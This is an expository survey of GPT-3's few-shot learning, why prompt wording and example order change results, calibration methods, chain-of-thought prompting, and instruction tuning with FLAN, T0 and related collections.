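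LAMBADA shows this most clearly. GPT-2 had often given a word that could continue the sentence but not end it. The GPT-3 team presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, each followed by its missing word, and accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. A single example in this format lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model needed several to recognise the pattern. The smallest model's accuracy fell by about 20 points even with several examples.

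GPT-3's French-to-English score was higher than that of the best supervised system Brown and colleagues had found, but they suspected that they had missed stronger ones. Like GPT-2, GPT-3 was much weaker at translating out of English than into it.

On the SuperGLUE test set, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model from 2018, had scored 69.0 after training on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 came close to the best system on a task about the causes and effects of everyday events, but its average was 17 points below the record. Few-shot prompting had become competitive with ordinary fine-tuning on some tasks and needed far fewer labelled examples, but the best fine-tuned systems usually still scored higher.

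### Arithmetic, scrambled words and invented words

Existing tests may resemble pages in the training data, so the team also made up its own tasks. The simplest was arithmetic, with questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" GPT-3 had to write the whole answer correctly.

| Addition | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Three digits | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
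| Four digits | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |

With five digits, few-shot accuracy was only 9 to 10%. Subtraction followed a similar pattern, and GPT-3 got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right. Memorised sums probably explain little of this. When Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", they found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a one, which suggests it was calculating imperfectly. But its accuracy fell with each extra digit, so it had not learned a method that worked reliably for numbers of any length.

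In the word puzzles, GPT-3 had to recover a common English word from a distorted version. One puzzle inserted a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". Accuracy was 8.3% zero-shot, 45.4% one-shot and 67.2% with 100 demonstrations. Another moved letters from the end of a word to the front, turning "inevitably" into "lyinevitab", and accuracy in the same three settings was 3.7%, 21.7% and 37.9%. These puzzles are harder for a language model than they look. Its tokens are mostly whole words or large parts of words, so it has to work out the spelling.

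The team thought GPT-3 was learning these puzzles from the prompt, since it could hardly do them zero-shot and web pages were unlikely to contain them. This is some of the paper's best evidence for learning, but a single demonstration also makes it much clearer what the puzzle is. GPT-3 could not reverse the letters of a word, scoring under 0.5% even with 100 demonstrations, so demonstrations evidently don't help when the model can't carry out the operation they illustrate.

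The researchers also tested GPT-3 on invented words, whose meanings must have come from the prompt. One prompt defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift," and added that the owner loved to play it at home. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it produced the past tense "screeghed". However, the task of using a word according to its definition is familiar from dictionaries and school exercises, and the researchers judged only a handful of examples by eye.

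### Where demonstrations failed

GPT-3 did badly at several tasks that require comparing two pieces of text. In WiC, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, the model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test data with 32 demonstrations, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt didn't fix this.

ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over three rounds, its creators chose examples that were difficult for language models. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds. Guessing would score about 33%, so only the third result was clearly above chance. The smaller models stayed close to chance on all three rounds.

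Brown and colleagues thought the cause might be that GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of the first sentence can't take the second into account. A bidirectional model such as BERT can use the words on both sides of every position, and they suggested that one of GPT-3's size might do better. They thought the training objective might also limit the model, because it gives every token equal weight regardless of importance.

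Later evidence suggests that reading in one direction doesn't fully explain GPT-3's chance-level score on WiC. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper, reports that a left-to-right model with 540 billion parameters beat chance on the task. More computation in training was enough, without the change in architecture that Brown and colleagues had proposed. Reading in one direction may still have made the task harder.

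### The growing few-shot advantage

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, supports the claim in its title largely by comparing models of different sizes. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, but few-shot scores rose faster. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, though they warned against treating the average as a rigorous benchmark.

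On SuperGLUE, the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores grew from about 10 points for the smallest model to 15 for the largest. Part of the gap is an artefact of one task, WiC, on which every model scored exactly 0% zero-shot. Guessing gets half the questions right, so the prompt or the scoring must have been at fault. Without WiC, the gap still more than doubles, from about 4 points for the smallest model to 9 for the largest.

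The pattern also varied between tasks. On TriviaQA, demonstrations added 3 points for the smallest model and 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but only 7 for GPT-3, the largest. GPT-3 may have relied less on demonstrations to interpret a plain question.

Even where the gap does grow, larger models need not be learning more from the demonstrations. Suppose a model answers correctly only if it identifies the task and is able to do it, and that demonstrations raise the chance of identifying the task from 50% to 90%, whatever the model's size. A small model that can do 10% of the questions then improves from 5% to 9%, while a large model that can do 80% improves from 40% to 72%. The gap is 4 points for the small model and 32 for the large one, although the demonstrations helped both equally in identifying the task.

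Brown and colleagues had somewhat more direct evidence from the puzzle with inserted punctuation. As they added demonstrations, accuracy rose more steeply for larger models. This shows that larger models gave more correct answers to the same prompts. But accuracy would also rise more steeply if larger models were better at the puzzle itself, for the same reason as in the example above.

The gap also depends on the zero-shot prompt. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested French-to-English translation on Curie, a smaller GPT-3 model that they believed had 13 billion parameters. With OpenAI's prompt format, ten demonstrations raised the score from 18.7 to 27.9 BLEU. When they labelled the two sentences "French:" and "English:" instead, Curie scored 33.3 with no demonstrations and 33.4 with ten. They concluded that the demonstrations had mostly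 indicated which task to do.

That seems right for translation, since ten sentences are too few to learn French from. But it was only one task, and OpenAI had reported 38.3 for its 13-billion-parameter model with 64 demonstrations, a number that Reynolds and McDonell couldn't test. The growing gap therefore shows that larger models benefited more from demonstrations on many tasks, but it is weak evidence that they got better at learning new tasks.

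### Prompts become a way to use a model

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 models through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive a continuation. Vanian (2020) reported in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* that this was OpenAI's first commercial product. OpenAI (2020) described the interface as "text in, text out" and told users they could "program" it by showing it a few examples. The service began as a private beta, with Reddit and the study-app company Quizlet among its first users.

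Customers couldn't download the weights because OpenAI wanted the revenue and the ability to cut off harmful uses, and the largest models were too expensive for most companies to run. The API offered further training on a customer's own data, but a prompt was much quicker to try. A developer could turn the same model into a translator or a grammar corrector by changing a few lines of text. Users began to share successful prompts on blogs and social media, and Reynolds and McDonell called prompting "programming in natural language".

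Demonstrations also had drawbacks. Someone had to find or write correct examples for every task, and the software had to send them again with every request. The examples took up space in the context window, which left less room for a long document. Many people with a question or request also have no examples to give, sometimes because they want the model to do something nobody has done yet.

Without demonstrations, GPT-3 was much less dependable. Its zero-shot score was about half its few-shot score on Natural Questions and about a third on WebQuestions. When Brown and colleagues gave it the opening sentence of a news story, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies. The model could already write news articles, and putting three complete ones in the prompt got it to do so reliably. It then wrote short articles from a title and subtitle, and about 80 readers distinguished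 them from human-written ones with only 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

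## Why does the form of a prompt change the result so much?

Demonstrations usually raised GPT-3's scores, but the size of the gain depended on which examples the prompt contained and even on their order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Calibrate Before Use* with SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four demonstrations and gave the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 each set in every possible order. Changing only the order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. In one case with two demonstrations, the model got 88.5% right when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did.

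Adding demonstrations did not reliably help. On DBPedia, where the model sorts texts into 14 topics, a single demonstration lowered the small model's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%. The largest GPT-3's accuracy also varied widely on some tasks. When Zhao and colleagues gave it five random sets of four demonstrations for sorting news stories by topic, its accuracy averaged 61.0% with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. They also wrote 15 formats for the film-review task. Some formats worked better than others on average, but accuracy depended heavily on the demonstrations under every format.

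Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four film-review demonstrations on models ranging from the smallest GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied little across orders on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but the standard deviation was 7.3 points when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

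Good orders of examples did not carry over between models either. One that gave 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% on the next size down. *Order Matters* (2025) still reports that universally good orders are hard to identify.

### A lean towards certain answers

Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability to GPT-3 favouring some answers regardless of the input. It favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that are common in web text. After three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, the small model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, although half of them were positive. On DBPedia it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the test contained equal numbers of each.

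Some of this is reasonable behaviour for a text predictor, since a word that has just appeared in a document often appears again. It also damages the model's output less than you would expect from the scores. With one film-review prompt, the model could separate good reviews from bad ones, but it gave nearly every review a high probability of being positive, so the usual cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. With a cut-off of 68%, the same outputs would have been 94% accurate.

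Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it without any, which they called contextual calibration. The evaluator keeps the prompt and its demonstrations but replaces the test input with something empty, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give each label the same probability. The evaluator divides each label's probability for a real input by its probability for the empty one, and picks the label with the largest result:

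predicted label = the y that maximises p(y | prompt, real input) / p(y | prompt, empty input)

If the empty input yields 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and a real review yields 0.6 and 0.4, the answer without calibration is "positive". Calibration divides each of the review's probabilities by the matching one for the empty input, which gives 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 for "positive" and 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33 for "negative". Rescaled to add up to one, these are about 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer flips to "negative". The flip makes sense because the review lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.7 to 0.6. With two labels, this calibration is equivalent to raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7.

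On the news-topic task with four demonstrations, calibration raised the largest GPT-3's average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation from 10.9 points to 1.3. With no demonstrations, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. In a few other settings, calibration made almost no difference or slightly lowered the score. The method also assumes that a model given an input with no content should treat all labels as equally likely, which suits a balanced test better than a task like detecting rare fraud.

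Lu and colleagues found the same bias in most of the example orders that performed badly, with the model choosing one label far too often. When they calibrated the largest GPT-2, its accuracy rose but still varied a lot with the order. The bias therefore explains a large part of the instability, but not all of it.

### Many wordings for one answer

A correct answer can also score poorly because the model gives more probability to another wording of it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rare phrase, so "puddle" can score higher.

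Their correction resembles calibration. It divides an answer's probability given the question by its probability after a short phrase suited to the task, such as "because" for questions about causes. Brown and colleagues had used a similar division on three datasets, but with the bare "Answer:" in place of that phrase. With this correction, a rare phrase can score highly if the question makes it much more likely.

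On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses an ending, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while comparing the average log-probability per token gave 77.2%. Within each test, only the arithmetic applied to the probabilities changed.

Competition between wordings can't explain every wrong choice. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this competition cannot change which option wins when the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the top two have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, at most 0.15 lies outside the listed options, and adding all of it to the runner-up would raise it only to 0.45. As the title says, getting a model to put more probability on the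 listed options does not always make it more accurate.

### Who chose the prompt?

If prompts differ this much, a published score depends on how the researchers chose theirs. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected that earlier work had often chosen prompts by comparing them on many held-out labelled examples, and then called the result few-shot. Brown and colleagues, for instance, had tuned the wording and the number of demonstrations this way on some tests. Perez and colleagues argued that if those labelled examples are available, the fair comparison is with a system trained on all of them.

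They then tested how well someone with only five examples could choose a prompt wording. The task was to complete facts such as a person's birthplace, with about 12 candidate wordings for each of 41 relations. One of their selection methods, cross-validation, puts four examples in the prompt, measures how well the model predicts the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been predicted once. Across nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the wordings chosen using five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for picking at random.

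The objection seems right about what a user with a handful of examples could expect from GPT-3. It applies less to what the model can do, because researchers used the held-out examples only to find the best wording, and the model's weights were the same for every wording.

### When the instruction describes the wrong task

A natural explanation is that good prompts explain the task better. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) tested this by comparing proper prompts with deliberately bad ones. The task was to decide whether one text follows from another. Some prompts asked this properly ("Are we justified in saying that…?"). Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, or inserted an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes.

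With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 did about as well with misleading and irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. That isn't too surprising, since the demonstrations could indicate the task by themselves. (For the other models in the study, "few-shot" means updating the weights on 4 to 256 examples, so those results are not about prompting in the GPT-3 paper's sense.)

The zero-shot results are harder to explain. Most models did barely better than chance without examples, so the informative case is T0, a model fine-tuned on dozens of other tasks written as instructions. Its most broadly trained version, T0++, got 78% right both when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?" and when it asked a question that correctly described the task. It would have scored 52.7% if it had judged grammar. T0++ did better with proper instructions on average, so the instructions did affect its answers. But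 a correct answer seems to be weak evidence that the model used the instruction the way a person would.

In Reynolds and McDonell's translation tests, a plain zero-shot prompt did as well as one with ten demonstrations, but adding a single demonstration to it lowered the score from 33.3 to 27.6 BLEU. They found from the outputs that the model had treated the example as the start of a continuing story, and that content from the example had appeared in the translation. A zero-shot prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator" scored 32.9.

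One view is that because the model was trained to continue documents, the prompt should look like a document in which a good answer comes next. On this view, an instruction is only one of several clues about what kind of document it is, which may be why a bad instruction sometimes does so little harm.

### Asking for the steps

The form of a prompt can affect how much work a model does before answering, as well as which task it takes up and how it expresses the answer. An ordinary demonstration for a word problem gives the question and then the number, so the model has to produce its own number at once. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, included the working in the demonstrations. In their example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The demonstrated answer first shows that 2 cans of 3 are 6 balls and that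 5 + 6 = 11, then gives the final answer.

When the demonstrations in a prompt show the steps of a solution, the model imitates them and writes out steps for the new problem. Each step becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next. With eight such demonstrations, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. It solved 17.9% with demonstrations that gave only the answers.

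Wei and colleagues tested several explanations for why showing the working in a prompt's demonstrations improves answers. Having the model write a row of dots before the answer, which added tokens but no content, didn't help. Putting the working after the answer didn't help either, so the gain came from having the steps available when the model produced its answer. Smaller models didn't benefit, and those well below about 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps. The style of the working mattered less, as demonstrations written by three different people all did much better than demonstrations without working.

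Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then dropped the demonstrations in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and gave the question and reasoning back to the model with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The table gives the results for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. MultiArith is an easier set of arithmetic word problems.

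| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, immediate answer | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight ordinary demonstrations | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| No demonstrations, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised accuracy far more than adding eight solved problems that did not show their working. The sentence also helped a model that had not been trained on instructions, raising PaLM's zero-shot score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%. However, it lowered accuracy by about four points on one test of common sense.

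The meaning of the words did matter when Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. Accuracy was 57.5% with "Let's think" alone, 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", which was slightly below the score with no added phrase. Webson and Pavlick's misleading prompts had still let the model answer the intended question in one word, but on MultiArith, a phrase that doesn't lead the model to write out its working leaves it without the intermediate results it needs.

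### Do demonstrations still help?

Many recent models reason at length without being asked. One is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving the model demonstrations, or few-shot prompting, "consistently degrades its performance", but gives no figures for the decline. It advises users to describe the problem and the output format directly.

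Later studies mostly agree. *From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that worked examples lowered the scores of five reasoning models on hard maths and science questions, even though the researchers picked examples relevant to each problem. In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning by altering the rules of everyday situations, a later version of R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model from Anthropic, fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) finds that for strong models worked examples mainly fix the format of the answer, and that eight selected examples usually do no better than none.

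Base models still depend on demonstrations more than instruction-tuned models do. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, found that demonstrations gave instruction-tuned models little or no gain but raised the scores of some models without such tuning by more than ten points. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, maths scores change substantially with the quality and length of the demonstrations, and longer worked solutions generally help. On the hardest problems, though, the model's developers use no demonstrations, because examples can limit how long it reasons. This could plausibly explain R1's trouble too.

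Demonstrations can also help a current model when the task is unfamiliar and it has no room to reason. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested this with graphs whose points were named after fruit. The model had to name the point two steps away in a certain direction, using at most 16 tokens and without explaining its answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right with 32 demonstrations, and the other strong models tested also improved substantially. Unlike with most school maths problems, the model can't easily guess this task's rule from the question.

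### How sensitive are newer models?

Instruction tuning has made plain requests work much better, but wording still affects the results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study in which the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model from Meta, were 45 points apart. Another study, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, found that paraphrasing the instructions changed which model performed best.

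Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded prompts for each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. When they let the model answer freely and had another language model judge whether the answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) also found, in 140,000 answers from four models, that differences between prompt formats depended strongly on whether the scoring program could read the answer.

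But the average score on a benchmark can stay steady even when rewording the questions turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. When people checked a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues are probably right that older work exaggerated prompt sensitivity, but they go a little too far in calling it largely an artefact.

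### What a failed prompt shows

One failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. With the same weights, text-davinci-002 solved 17.7% of MultiArith problems with one prompt and 78.7% with another. The problem persists in newer tests. On one task in *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a collection of Finnish benchmarks, four models scored above 60% when the evaluators ranked the answers as continuations of the text, but close to chance when the prompt presented the same task as multiple choice.

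A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability if it persists when the prompt is reworded, includes demonstrations and leaves room for reasoning, and when the scoring accepts any correct wording. GPT-3's failure to reverse the letters of a word is therefore more convincing than its zero-shot failures, because it persisted even after 100 demonstrations. But *The Wording Effect* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks report accuracy on a single phrasing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that studies publish the exact prompt, how many variants they tried and how they combined the scores. Perez and colleagues' objection applies again when an evaluator tries many variants, so an evaluator who reports the best one should measure it on questions that were not used to choose it.

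## How did training on instructions improve zero-shot performance?

Base models of GPT-3's generation often continued a request instead of carrying it out. Wei and colleagues give an example from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, the model wrote "The dog runs after the cat". It scored near zero on most tasks that required it to generate text from plain instructions.

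In 2021, three groups of researchers tried similar forms of instruction tuning. They rewrote examples from existing labelled datasets as instructions with answers, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on many tasks at once. They tested the model on tasks left out of this training to see whether what it had learned carried over.

### Instructions written for crowdworkers

*Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced Natural Instructions, a dataset based on instructions that other researchers had written for the paid workers who built nine datasets. It splits these instructions into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or a wrong answer for a multiple-choice test. Each task has a definition, a list of things to avoid, and usually examples of good and bad answers.

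They fine-tuned BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. It scored 32 on a version of ROUGE, compared with 13 for a BART model trained and tested on the same inputs without instructions. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since a passage alone doesn't indicate whether the output should be a question or an answer. The more informative result is that tuning on more tasks kept improving the model with instructions but didn't improve the other one. With a short prompt and a definition but no examples, the model with instructions still scored 30.

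BART also beat GPT-3, which was over a thousand times larger and scored 24 with the same instructions. But BART's lead depended on the examples of bad answers in the instructions. When Mishra and colleagues removed them, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's only to 35. BART models trained on each test task's own data averaged 66, so there was much room for improvement.

### How Google built FLAN

Wei and colleagues applied the idea to LaMDA-PT and called the result FLAN. They collected 62 public datasets and grouped them into 12 clusters by task type, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn an example into an instruction. One inference template has the model decide whether the first of two sentences entails the second. Up to three of the ten templates reversed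 the task, for example by having the model write a film review with a given sentiment.

To test a cluster of tasks, they tuned a separate copy of LaMDA-PT on the other clusters, leaving out any that were closely related. For instance, a model tested on inference was not tuned on recognising paraphrases, because paraphrases also follow from each other.

They ended each classification prompt with the word "OPTIONS" and the list of permitted answers. Tuning took about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and used at most 250 million tokens, roughly 0.01% of the 2.49 trillion in LaMDA-PT's pretraining data.

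The table compares FLAN with its base model and with GPT-3. FLAN's scores are averages over several instruction templates. In StoryCloze, the model must choose the right ending to a short story. SST-2 and ANLI are the sentiment and inference tests described earlier.

| Test | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | LaMDA-PT few-shot | FLAN zero-shot | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
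| English to French (BLEU) | 11.2 | 31.5 | 32.9 | 25.2 | 32.6 |
| SST-2 (accuracy, %) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| StoryCloze (accuracy, %) | 79.5 | 83.7 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| ANLI, second round (accuracy, %) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 34.0 |

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. These counts use whichever template did best on development data, so Perez and colleagues' objection to choosing prompts with labelled examples applies too. The choice of template made little difference in translation, but on CommitmentBank, an inference test with only 56 questions, FLAN averaged 64.1% with a standard deviation of 14.7 points between templates.

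GPT-3 and FLAN also differ in size and pretraining data, so LaMDA-PT is the better comparison. On translation and sentiment, tuning raised the zero-shot score to about what LaMDA-PT had reached with five demonstrations. On ANLI, tuning helped LaMDA-PT but demonstrations didn't. LaMDA-PT's zero-shot scores may be too low, though, because Wei and colleagues gave it, unchanged, the prompts that OpenAI had tuned for GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell had shown how much a better translation prompt could help.

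### What the gains depended on

Wei and colleagues changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered. They first varied the number of tuning clusters from one to seven, always testing on inference, common sense and factual questions. The average score on these three rose with nearly every added cluster and had not levelled off at seven, though sentiment analysis added almost nothing. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. Writing more templates for each dataset barely helped, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

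They then removed the instructions from the tuning data to check whether practice on many tasks would be enough alone. In one version, the model saw only inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. In another, each input began with a label naming the task and dataset.

| Added to the input during tuning | Added to the input at test time | Average score on four held-out clusters |
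|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 55.2 |
| Nothing | Instructions | 37.3 |
| Task and dataset name | Instructions | 46.6 |
| Task and dataset name | Task and dataset name | 47.0 |

The score of 37.3 exaggerates the effect somewhat, because that model was given instructions for the first time in the test. The last row is a fairer comparison, since tuning and testing used the same format, and its score is still 8 points below FLAN's. So instructions seem to do more than identify the dataset an example came from. A plausible reason is that an instruction for a new task reuses words from the instructions for old tasks, while the name of a new dataset may give the model very little information.

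The effect of instruction tuning also depended on model size. Tuning clearly improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it for models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 tuning tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

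Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already looked like text completion. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 56.4%. This makes sense if instruction tuning mainly helps a model understand the request, because a model trained to predict text already continues a paragraph without being told to. But there are exceptions, since accuracy rose almost 13 points on StoryCloze, which is also a completion task.

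Adding demonstrations improved FLAN's average score on every cluster and reduced the differences in score between templates. FLAN also failed at some very simple requests. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

### Why T0 worked at a smaller size

A month after FLAN, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) presented T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. Thirty-six contributors wrote its prompts, following instructions that encouraged variety. In one prompt, the speaker runs the question-and-answer website Quora and asks whether two posts are the same question and can be merged.

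The researchers trained one main model, T0, and held out four types of task at once: inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses. T0 matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 was 16 times larger. T0's scores were medians over all prompts, while OpenAI had published one GPT-3 score per dataset, probably from its best prompt.

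The two exceptions were HellaSwag and Winogrande, a pronoun test. When Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from the HellaSwag prompts, T0's median accuracy rose from 33.7% to 57.9%, about the same as FLAN's. Removing them from the Winogrande prompts made no real difference.

T0's method also helped at 3 billion parameters, which is hard to reconcile with FLAN getting worse at 8 billion. The type of model may explain the difference. T0 started from T5, a Google model with a bidirectional encoder, like BERT, and a decoder that writes the answer from left to right. T5 was pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, then trained for a shorter period on ordinary next-token prediction. FLAN's base model processed text only from left to right.

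In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) pretrained models with six combinations of architecture and objective. Each model was trained on 168 billion tokens and had about 5 billion parameters, or 11 billion if it included an encoder. Straight after pretraining, the left-to-right models trained to predict the next token had the best zero-shot scores. After tuning on T0's data, the best scores came from models that had been pretrained to fill in missing text and could use context from both directions within the input.

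The other explanation is the prompts, which Webson and colleagues think may have been more varied for T0 than for FLAN. Using more prompts per dataset raised T0's median score on 8 of 11 datasets, whereas extra templates had hardly helped FLAN.

A later experiment suggests that FLAN's data was not the whole problem. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) used the 2021 FLAN data to tune a T5 model with 3 billion parameters, which then scored 41.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing would give 25%. MMLU is a milder test than a cluster of tasks missing from the tuning data, because the FLAN data already includes multiple-choice science questions, and the study reports no score for the model before tuning. Still, the type of model looks like the more important difference. None of these experiments explains why tuning made the smaller FLAN models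 *worse*. A lack of capacity can't be the general explanation if a smaller T5 model had enough capacity for a similar mixture of tasks.

### Thousands of tasks

FLAN's results suggested that more kinds of task would help, so researchers built much larger collections of tasks. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) gathered 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors, with task definitions averaging 57 words. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 757 of these tasks and tested it on 119 English tasks from held-out types. They also dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task.

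The tuned model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on ROUGE. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, scored 52.1, GPT-3 scored 45.0 and T0 scored 32.3. Models trained on the test tasks' own data scored 74.3. Each prompt contained a task definition and two demonstrations, so these are few-shot scores in the GPT-3 paper's terms. A smaller Tk-Instruct with 3 billion parameters scored 54.3 with demonstrations and 45.0 without them.

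T0 scored barely higher than the T5 model it came from (30.2) or than copying the answer from a random demonstration (28.5). The researchers suspect that T0's short, conversational prompts had prepared it poorly for their long definitions. Similarly, their own model tuned only on demonstrations did badly when given only a definition, and the one tuned only on definitions did badly when given only demonstrations. A model that learns to follow one style of instruction evidently may not be able to follow another. Tk-Instruct was trained on the test's format, which probably explains some of its lead.

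Each doubling of the number of training tasks added about the same amount to the score, but adding more examples of each task stopped helping after 64. A model with 770 million parameters tuned on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, about the same as the 48.4 scored by a model with 3 billion parameters tuned on 128 tasks, so training on a greater variety of tasks could partly make up for a smaller model.

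Google's next collection, Flan 2022, combined most of the earlier ones into 1,836 tasks and added demonstrations and worked reasoning to some of the prompts. Google used it to tune T5 and PaLM, producing Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) reports that this tuning improved the largest PaLM model by an average of 9.4%.

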